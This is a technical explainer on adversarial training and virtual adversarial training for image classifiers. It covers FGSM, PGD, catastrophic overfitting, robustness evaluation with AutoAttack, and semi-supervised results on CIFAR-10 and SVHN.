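# Adversarial regularization and adversarial training: smooth predictions and robustness to attacks

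## What do smoothness, robustness and generalization mean?

Adversarial training and adversarial regularization both train a machine-learning model by finding the small change to an input that does the most harm, then adjusting the model so that such a change does less. Adversarial training is usually meant to make a classifier give the right label on inputs that an attacker has altered. Adversarial regularization penalizes a model when its output shifts under a small shift of the input, and people mostly use it to improve accuracy on ordinary data. Some researchers treat these two goals as mutually exclusive. Judging that claim requires careful definitions of "smooth", "robust" and "generalize", which much of the literature uses loosely.

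### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier maps inputs to class probabilities. The input x might be an image, written as a list of pixel values. A network computes a raw score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, such as 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, and crossing it changes the label.

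In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network assign it to a different class. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. One of their small networks for handwritten digits misclassified every training image after a tailored change averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, but random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused that network no errors.

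In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up across many dimensions. Take a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the score rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.1, shifting each pixel by 0.05 raises the score by 3.92. They tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel moved by 0.25, an amount that leaves the digits readable to people.

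The changes in adversarial examples are often invisible, but they don't have to be. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gives the example of a printed patch that causes classifiers to label a scene "toaster". Anyone can see the patch, but it is still an adversarial example because someone designed it to cause a mistake. Work on smoothness and robustness nearly always concerns the narrower case of small, deliberate changes to an input.

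### How large is a small change?

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. Two norms are most common. The max norm, written ‖·‖∞, is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. The Euclidean norm, written ‖·‖₂, is the ordinary length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. If an attacker changes three pixels by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the change has max norm 0.04 and Euclidean norm 0.05.

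The two measures can differ greatly in large images. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.25 gives a max norm of 0.25 and a Euclidean norm of 7. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. Of these two changes, a max-norm limit of 0.25 allows only the first and a Euclidean limit of 1 allows only the second, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical max-norm radius is 0.031. That is about 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

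### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the perturbation radius. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify 30 of those 90 with changes within the radius. Clean accuracy is then 90% and robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can also leave an input unchanged.

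Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the same bookkeeping as an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack (10% here). Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary (30%).

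*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier as robust at a point if its prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around that point, and as "astute" there if that prediction is also correct. Robust accuracy counts only the astute points, so a classifier that gives the same wrong label throughout the ball around an image is robust at that image, but the image does not count toward its robust accuracy.

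Experimenters can't check every point in a ball, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed. Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the model's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Ten such steps at radius 0.031 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.81% to 0.00%.

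"Generalization" also has two uses. One is the gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 100% on its training images and 93.81% on new ones, so its gap was 6.19 percentage points. In papers on language models, the word more often means the level of performance on new, unaltered data, which is clean accuracy. A model that scores 60% on both training and test data has no gap, but it is less accurate on new data than the CIFAR-10 network. From here on, better generalization in a language paper means higher clean accuracy.

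### Smoothness, KL divergence and margin

Smoothness describes how little a model's output changes when its input changes a little. The standard measure is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change near a point:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Here f(x) is the model's list of outputs, and x′ ranges over the inputs within the radius. A lower constant means a smoother model. Suppose a two-class model gives an image 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", and the steepest change nearby takes these to 0.60 and 0.40 at a distance of 0.03. The outputs move by 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total, so the constant is 0.6 / 0.03 = 20.

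Yang and colleagues averaged this ratio over test images, measuring the output change as the sum of absolute changes and the input change in the max norm. The average for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 425.71. Such a figure is useful mainly for comparing models measured in the same way, because using a different norm, or raw scores instead of probabilities, changes the scale. It can also be too low, because a gradient search can miss the steepest change.

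Many training methods measure the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. For two lists of probabilities p and q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence equals zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, the divergence from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40) is 0.226. Swapping the lists gives 0.311, so KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense, and the order in which a method compares the two outputs affects the penalty. The formula doesn't use the true label, so one can compute the divergence between a model's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy without knowing what the image shows.

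The margin is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, so it depends on the label. If the model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", the margin is 0.5 when the animal is a cat and −0.5 when it is a dog. A negative margin means the model's answer is wrong. The margin is a difference between outputs, whereas the perturbation radius is a distance between inputs. For a given margin, an image's distance from the decision boundary depends on how fast the scores change between the image and the boundary.

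Robustness can't be safely inferred from smoothness alone. Suppose a small perturbation moves a model's predicted probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40). The KL divergence is 0.226, and the predicted label stays the same. If a perturbation of the same size moves another model's probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the divergence is only 0.0008, but the label changes. The second model is much smoother at that point, but its margin is so small that even a tiny change in the probabilities flips the label.

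### Smooth but useless, accurate but fragile

Smoothness and robust accuracy are not very informative without clean accuracy. A model that predicts "frog" with probability 1 for every CIFAR-10 image is perfectly smooth, because its Lipschitz constant and the KL divergence between any two of its outputs are both zero. One test image in ten is a frog, so the model's clean accuracy is 10%. Its robust accuracy is also 10% at any attack radius, which is higher than the ordinary network's 0.00%.

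By contrast, the ordinary network labels almost 94% of test images correctly, yet PGD found an image that it mislabels within 0.031 of every one of them. High clean accuracy means that most test points fall on the right side of the decision boundary, but they can still be very close to it.

Zhang and colleagues give a toy problem that shows both extremes. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. A classifier that learns the stripes exactly makes no errors on clean inputs. But every point lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker who can move the input that far can always flip the answer, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. Its robust error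 of 50% is the lowest any classifier can achieve here.

The example proves that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can be different functions. In the striped problem, a move of ε can carry a point into the other class, but the definition of robust error still uses the point's original label. The example may not apply to photographs, because whether real classes are that close together is an empirical question.

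### Flat minima are something else

A second kind of smoothness, which has its own large literature, is easy to confuse with the one above. Training adjusts a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its function, to lower a loss, which measures error on the training data. This second kind of smoothness concerns how much the loss rises when the weights, rather than the inputs, change a little. If it barely rises, the network is at a "flat minimum"; if it rises steeply, the minimum is "sharp". Some papers also call the loss flat when it changes slowly around an input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) does so for plots of the loss around a clean image.

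Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp, meaning highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, without changing any of the network's predictions. Their argument uses rectifier units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If you multiply the weights entering a layer of these units by a positive number and divide the weights leaving it by the same number, the network still computes the same function. For example, a network that multiplies a positive input x by one weight and then by another outputs x whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01. The two versions therefore have the same smoothness in the input, the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. But adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output to 1.1x in the first version and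 11x in the second, so the second version is far more sensitive to changes in its weights.

In practice the two properties are often related. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁, so that sensitivity to one constrains sensitivity to the other:

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

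The left side measures how fast the output changes with the input, and the last factor on the right measures how fast it changes with the first-layer weights. In their experiments on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, networks' sensitivity to their weights correlated strongly and positively with their sensitivity to their inputs. The bound also depends on the size of W₁, which changes when the layers are rescaled, so flatness controls input smoothness only while the first-layer weights stay moderate. The result is therefore consistent with that of Dinh and colleagues.

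The inference from flat minima to resistance against attacks is less secure. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, argue that flatness protects only a small neighbourhood of a point, and they observe that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that their formula for the local guarantee can fail, using a three-example dataset on which the loss rises over 210 times as much as the formula allows. The formula omits a term that cancels on average over the training set but not at each individual example. This counterexample undermines the local guarantee but does not affect the observation about confident errors. Flatness in the weights is therefore poor evidence of either smoothness in the input or robust accuracy.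 Throughout this report, "smooth" means smooth with respect to the input.

Does training a model for smooth outputs conflict with training it to withstand attacks? If so, does the conflict reduce smoothness, robust accuracy or clean accuracy?

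## How does adversarial training defend a classifier?

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's loss on altered copies of the training images, whereas ordinary training uses the images themselves. At every training step, an attack makes new copies to exploit the network's current weaknesses. Each copy keeps the label of the image it came from.

### From adversarial examples to a training objective

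Szegedy and colleagues were already mixing adversarial examples into the training data in 2013. The mixture helped somewhat, but finding each example took an expensive search, which made large experiments impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

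Here δ is the change to the image x, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, no other change within the max-norm radius ε could raise it more.

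They then trained a network to classify handwritten digits, weighting the losses on clean and FGSM examples equally. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead with random noise, which raised or lowered each pixel by ε, still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. In this early experiment, adversarial training also reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. However, the 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the same one-step attack that produced the training examples.

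Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal without tying it to any particular attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

For an image x with label y, the inner maximization searches for the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that raises the loss most. 𝔼 averages these worst losses over the data distribution 𝒟, which the training set approximates. The outer minimization then searches for the weights θ that minimize this average.

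Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean cat photograph, but only 0.2 on the worst altered copy within the radius. Ordinary training uses the clean photograph's loss of 0.105, so the image has little effect on the weights, while adversarial training uses the altered copy's loss of 1.609, so the effect is still large. Adversarial training keeps the label "cat" for the altered copy, which assumes that no allowed change turns the cat into something else.

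Adversarial training has to put the whole ball around each training image on the right side of the decision boundary, while ordinary training only has to put the image itself there. This can require a much more complicated boundary, and Mądry and colleagues found that it takes a larger network. When they trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

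### One training step on CIFAR-10

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 each. One training step, which in practice handles a batch of images at once, goes as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to each pixel.
2. Run the altered image forward through the network to get the loss, then run the calculation backward to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. The weights stay fixed.
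3. Move each pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that is now more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit, and keep all pixels within the valid brightness range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat the gradient calculation, the move and the projection until there have been seven moves.
6. Compute the loss on the final image with its true label, and adjust the weights to lower it.

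In symbols, each move and projection is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where xᵗ is the altered image after t moves, α is the step size and Π is the projection. Consider a pixel that starts 5/255 above its original value and whose gradient stays positive. The first move takes it to 7/255 above, the second would take it to 9/255, and the projection brings it back to 8/255.

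Danskin's theorem gives some theoretical support for updating the weights at the altered image. It implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes a smoothly differentiable function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

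They also checked whether PGD tends to get stuck at poor solutions. For several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball. The attack ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks that rely only on gradients would do little better. The experiment makes this plausible for those networks, though every run could have missed a rare, much more harmful perturbation.

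### What the attack costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images. Seven-step PGD training needs eight of each, seven to build the attack and one to update the weights. FGSM training needs two of each.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed these methods on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. One epoch (a pass through the training data) took 104.94 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25.36 seconds with FGSM. A third method, "free" adversarial training, took 13.08 seconds because it uses a single backward pass to update both the image and the weights. PGD took about eight times as long per epoch as the free method, and FGSM about twice as long, consistent with the number of passes each method needs.

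Total training time depends on the number of epochs as well as the time per epoch. To reach 45% robust accuracy, "free" training needed 80 epochs and PGD needed 10, and both took about 17 minutes. FGSM needed 15 epochs and took just over six minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is much cheaper, but it can fail completely. Wong and colleagues trained networks at radius 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts:

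| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, starting at the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They named this sudden drop to zero in PGD accuracy during training "catastrophic overfitting". Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, since the two networks with no robustness score at least as well on clean images as the others.

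In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse by training a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, a one-step attack, at radius 8/255 and testing it throughout training with both FGSM and PGD. Until about epoch 23, FGSM worked nearly as well as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone testing only with FGSM would have thought the network's robustness had doubled.

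Their explanation is that the loss stopped being close to linear around each image. FGSM calculates the gradient only at the clean image and relies on it pointing the same way throughout the ball. To test this, they compared the gradient's direction at each image with its direction at a random point nearby. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the average similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The FGSM step then no longer produced harmful perturbations, so training on its results did not teach the network to resist them.

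The two papers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to more varied perturbations, including changes smaller than the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every pixel forced to the edge of its allowed range. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the usual version, so variety made no visible difference. They argue that a random start mainly makes the perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. They have good evidence for this, because reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without any randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% they got with a random start.

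It also suggests that a random start won't prevent collapse at larger radii, and in their experiments robust accuracy with a random start was 0% at 10/255. Longer training can also cause collapse despite a random start. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, though training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Here, regularizing the network's behaviour around each image made adversarial training more effective. Even without such a penalty, plain FGSM training didn't collapse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at radii of 2/255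 and 4/255.

### Estimating robust accuracy

A weak attack is a bigger problem in testing than in training, because it makes a fragile network look robust. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with several attacks at the same radius. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Its true robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 45.8%.

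They also give an example of a misleading one-step test. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. But an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

PGD can also make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify a badly chosen step size and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, as two common causes. If a network gives the true class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large number can cause this without changing any predicted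 label. In one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. This is a form of gradient masking, in which unhelpful gradients make a network look robust.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between class scores by another gap between scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. On 43 models, PGD with its best fixed setting and cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The version with automatic step sizes and the new loss reduced it to 48.53%.

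PGD looks for the most harmful change within a fixed radius, whereas AutoAttack's third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between these two goals. The fourth component, Square Attack, tries out changes using only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

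An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network correctly labels 100 clean images. One attack fools it on 40 of them and another on 42, with 35 in common. Together the two attacks fool it on 47, so at most 53 images are robust, fewer than the 60 that withstand the first attack or the 58 that withstand the second.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since it can still miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. Researchers still use it widely. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 validation images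 for each model it examined.

### What adversarial training does not guarantee

The training objective covers only the perturbations in the chosen set. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network at a max-norm radius of 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD fell sharply at radii just beyond that. The network withstood some attacks limited by the Euclidean norm, but the objective did not guarantee this. Training against small changes to every pixel also does not guarantee protection against a printed patch, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

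An image would be guaranteed safe from every perturbation in the set if one could compute the true worst-case loss and show that it was too low for a wrong label. PGD can't provide this guarantee because the highest loss it finds may be below the true maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that finding the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Good results on the training images don't guarantee robustness on new ones either. Robust accuracy on test images can decline slowly as adversarial training continues, a separate problem called robust overfitting.

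Formal verification can measure robust accuracy exactly for very small networks. Wong and colleagues used it on two small digit classifiers at radius 0.1. The PGD-trained classifier kept 97.66% accuracy under the attack, but verification established 96.7%, so the attack had overestimated robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time at radius 0.3, or for networks trained on larger datasets such as CIFAR-10.

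## How does adversarial regularization smooth a model's predictions?

Adversarial regularization compares the network's output on an altered image with its output on the original, so it doesn't need labels, unlike adversarial training. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced adversarial regularization under the name virtual adversarial training (VAT) in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. The word "virtual" refers to using the network's current prediction in place of the true label.

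### The penalty

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, give the fullest account of the method. Its objective is the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_j)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_j+\delta_j)\big)$$

The first term averages the loss over the n labelled examples. The second averages a penalty, weighted by λ, over all N examples, labelled or not. For each example, the inner maximization searches for the change δ, of Euclidean length at most ε, that moves the network's probabilities f furthest from their values at the clean input.

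If the worst change moves the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40), as in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.226 whichever animal the photograph shows. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if it shows a cat and 2.303 if it shows a dog, so only the ordinary loss trains the network toward the right answer. If the photograph has no label, the ordinary loss can't be computed, but the penalty is still 0.226.

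When VAT updates the weights, it treats the clean output and the perturbation as fixed. Training therefore pulls the output on the perturbed input towards the output on the original. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues also tried to account for how the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change, but that derivative was too volatile to be useful.

Some models predict a single number instead of class probabilities. For these, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH*, replace the KL divergence with a squared difference:

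$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)^2$$

If the worst perturbation moves a predicted score from 3.0 to 3.4, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. For a linear model with weight vector w, the worst perturbation of length ε points along w, and the penalty is ε²‖w‖². This has the same form as weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights.

In deeper networks, weight decay and the smoothness penalty behave differently. The discussion of flat minima compared two equivalent networks, one with weights of 1 and 1 and the other with weights of 100 and 0.01. The weight decay penalty is 2 for the first and about 10,000 for the second. The smoothness penalty is the same for both because it depends only on the network's outputs.

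### Finding the worst direction

The KL divergence D(δ) between the outputs at x and at x + δ is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0. That makes δ = 0 a minimum, so the gradient there is zero. FGSM chooses its perturbation from the gradient at the clean image, so it can't find a direction here.

The second derivatives do. For small δ,

$$D(\delta)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

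where H is a matrix with one row and one column for each input coordinate, recording how sharply D curves in every direction. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Among all changes of length ε, the one that makes this expression largest points along the eigenvector u with the largest eigenvalue, μ₁:

$$\delta^{*}\approx\varepsilon u,\qquad D(\delta^{*})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\mu_1$$

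A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so H has more than nine million entries, and the time to compute its exact eigenvectors grows with the cube of the input size. VAT instead uses power iteration, which starts with a random direction d of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than the rest, so d turns towards u.

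If an image has two pixels, and H has curvature 4 along the first and 1 along the second, the worst change of size ε alters only the first pixel and gives a divergence of 2ε². A random starting direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.04ε². Multiplying it by H yields (2.4, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.95, 0.32) and gives 1.85ε². One iteration raises the divergence from 52% of the maximum to over 92%.

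VAT never has to build H, because a difference between two gradients approximates the product Hd:

$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla D(\xi d)-\nabla D(0)}{\xi}=\frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}$$

Here ξ is a tiny number, 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. The second gradient is zero, so a single gradient computation is enough. With one power iteration, the penalty for an input x takes five steps:

1. Run x through the network and store the output probabilities.
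2. Pick a random direction d of length 1 and add ξd to x.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the stored output and the output at x + ξd, and run the calculation backward to get its gradient with respect to the input.
4. Rescale that gradient to length ε. This is the perturbation δ.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the stored output and the output at x + δ, and adjust the weights to lower it together with the ordinary loss.

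An update then needs three backward passes, for the ordinary loss, the direction and the penalty, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. The approximation gives δ and −δ the same value, so the random start determines which one the method uses, even though one may do more harm than the other at a realistic radius.

More iterations did not lower the error in Miyato and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, where it was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They conclude that the largest eigenvalue was far larger than the second, but warn that this need not hold for other data. The form of the output also helps by limiting the number of non-zero eigenvalues. In a two-class model, the probabilities can change in only one independent way, so H has a single non-zero eigenvalue and one exact multiplication finds u. With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues.

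### Choosing the radius

VAT has two settings, the penalty weight λ and the perturbation radius ε. When ε is small, the penalty is about ½λε²μ₁, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling λ, and only one of them needs tuning. The VAT paper's benchmark tests all used λ = 1, with ε chosen by accuracy on held-out validation images.

The radius in adversarial training describes what an attacker may do, whereas VAT uses whatever radius gives the best clean accuracy, which can be large. On CIFAR-10, the best radius produced altered images that the VAT paper describes as "on the verge of total corruption". Accuracy fell at still larger radii, which the paper attributes to smoothing the network's output over images that look nothing like real photographs.

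### Why unlabelled examples help

A simple case shows where the penalty presses hardest. For a two-class linear model that gives one class probability p, Miyato and colleagues derived an approximate penalty of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^{2}\|w\|^{2}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The penalty is therefore about 25 times larger for an input on the decision boundary than for one that the model classifies with 99% confidence. Training can lower the total penalty by shrinking w, which flattens the model's output everywhere, or by moving the boundary to a region that contains few inputs. Flattening raises the ordinary loss, which is lower when the model classifies the labelled examples correctly and confidently. Minimizing both terms together therefore pushes the boundary into the gaps between groups of examples, and unlabelled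 examples show where those gaps are.

They demonstrated this in 2017 with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points on a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through clusters of points, and the penalty was high along it. The boundary then moved away from the clusters until points in the same cluster mostly received the same label.

This works only if the gaps in the data separate the classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier meant to recognize ten people from a few photographs of each. Random photographs of strangers are easy to collect, but almost none show any of the ten. In the paper's experiments, methods that learn from unlabelled data could do much worse when the unlabelled images came from different classes than the labelled ones.

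Smoothness alone doesn't put the boundary in the right place either. The 2015 paper notes that weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and random noise can all make a network equally smooth around the training points if they are strong enough. They do this by flattening the output everywhere, which reduces accuracy.

### Results on images

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the worst direction matters by comparing VAT with a version that uses the same KL penalty but picks δ at random. In the first two rows below, the networks trained on a small number of labeled images and on the remaining training images without labels. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

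| Dataset | Error without penalty | Error with random directions | Error with VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| Handwritten digits, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |

VAT did better in every row, including those where every training image had a label. The networks differ between datasets, so the two CIFAR-10 rows don't measure the value of extra labels. The columns may also compare perturbations of different sizes, since validation accuracy determined the radius. The search for the handwritten digits covered radii up to 50 for random directions but only up to 5 for VAT.

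Another experiment on the digits did use the same radius, 2.0, for both methods. The random version used its best penalty weight, 7, compared with 1 for VAT, and averaged nine random perturbations per update to make training steadier. VAT still performed better, so neither the radius nor noisy updates can fully explain its advantage.

The eigenvalues may explain this. At small radii, a random perturbation produces an average divergence of ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue, while VAT penalizes ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue. In the two-pixel example, these values are 1.25ε² and 2ε². If only one of 3,072 eigenvalues were above zero, a random perturbation would on average produce 1/3,072 of the worst-case divergence. A random direction in a large image is nearly perpendicular to any one sensitive direction, which is also why training on random noise gave so little protection against FGSM.

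Without those baselines, it is unclear how much the unlabelled images contributed. Oliver and colleagues tested a baseline and several methods on the same network design, with 1,000 tuning trials each. VAT cut the error from 20.26% to 13.86% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 12.83% to 5.63% on SVHN with 1,000 labels. It had the lowest error of any single method they tried, though on SVHN it led the next best by only 0.02 percentage points. Adding a penalty on unconfident predictions lowered the CIFAR-10 error to 13.13%. However, a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and then trained on the same 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, without unlabelled images, reached 12.09%.

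Semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled data, has since largely moved to other methods. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses the network to predict a label for a slightly shifted or flipped image. If the prediction has high confidence, the method trains the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. This reached errors of 4.26% on CIFAR-10 and 2.28% on SVHN with the same numbers of labels, although in a different set-up. *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models pre-trained on images and text generally beat semi-supervised methods when labels are scarce, except on low-resolution images or data without clear semantic structure. The VAT penalty still has specialist uses; for example, *CPDA* (2026) applies it when adapting a time-series classifier to a new source of data.

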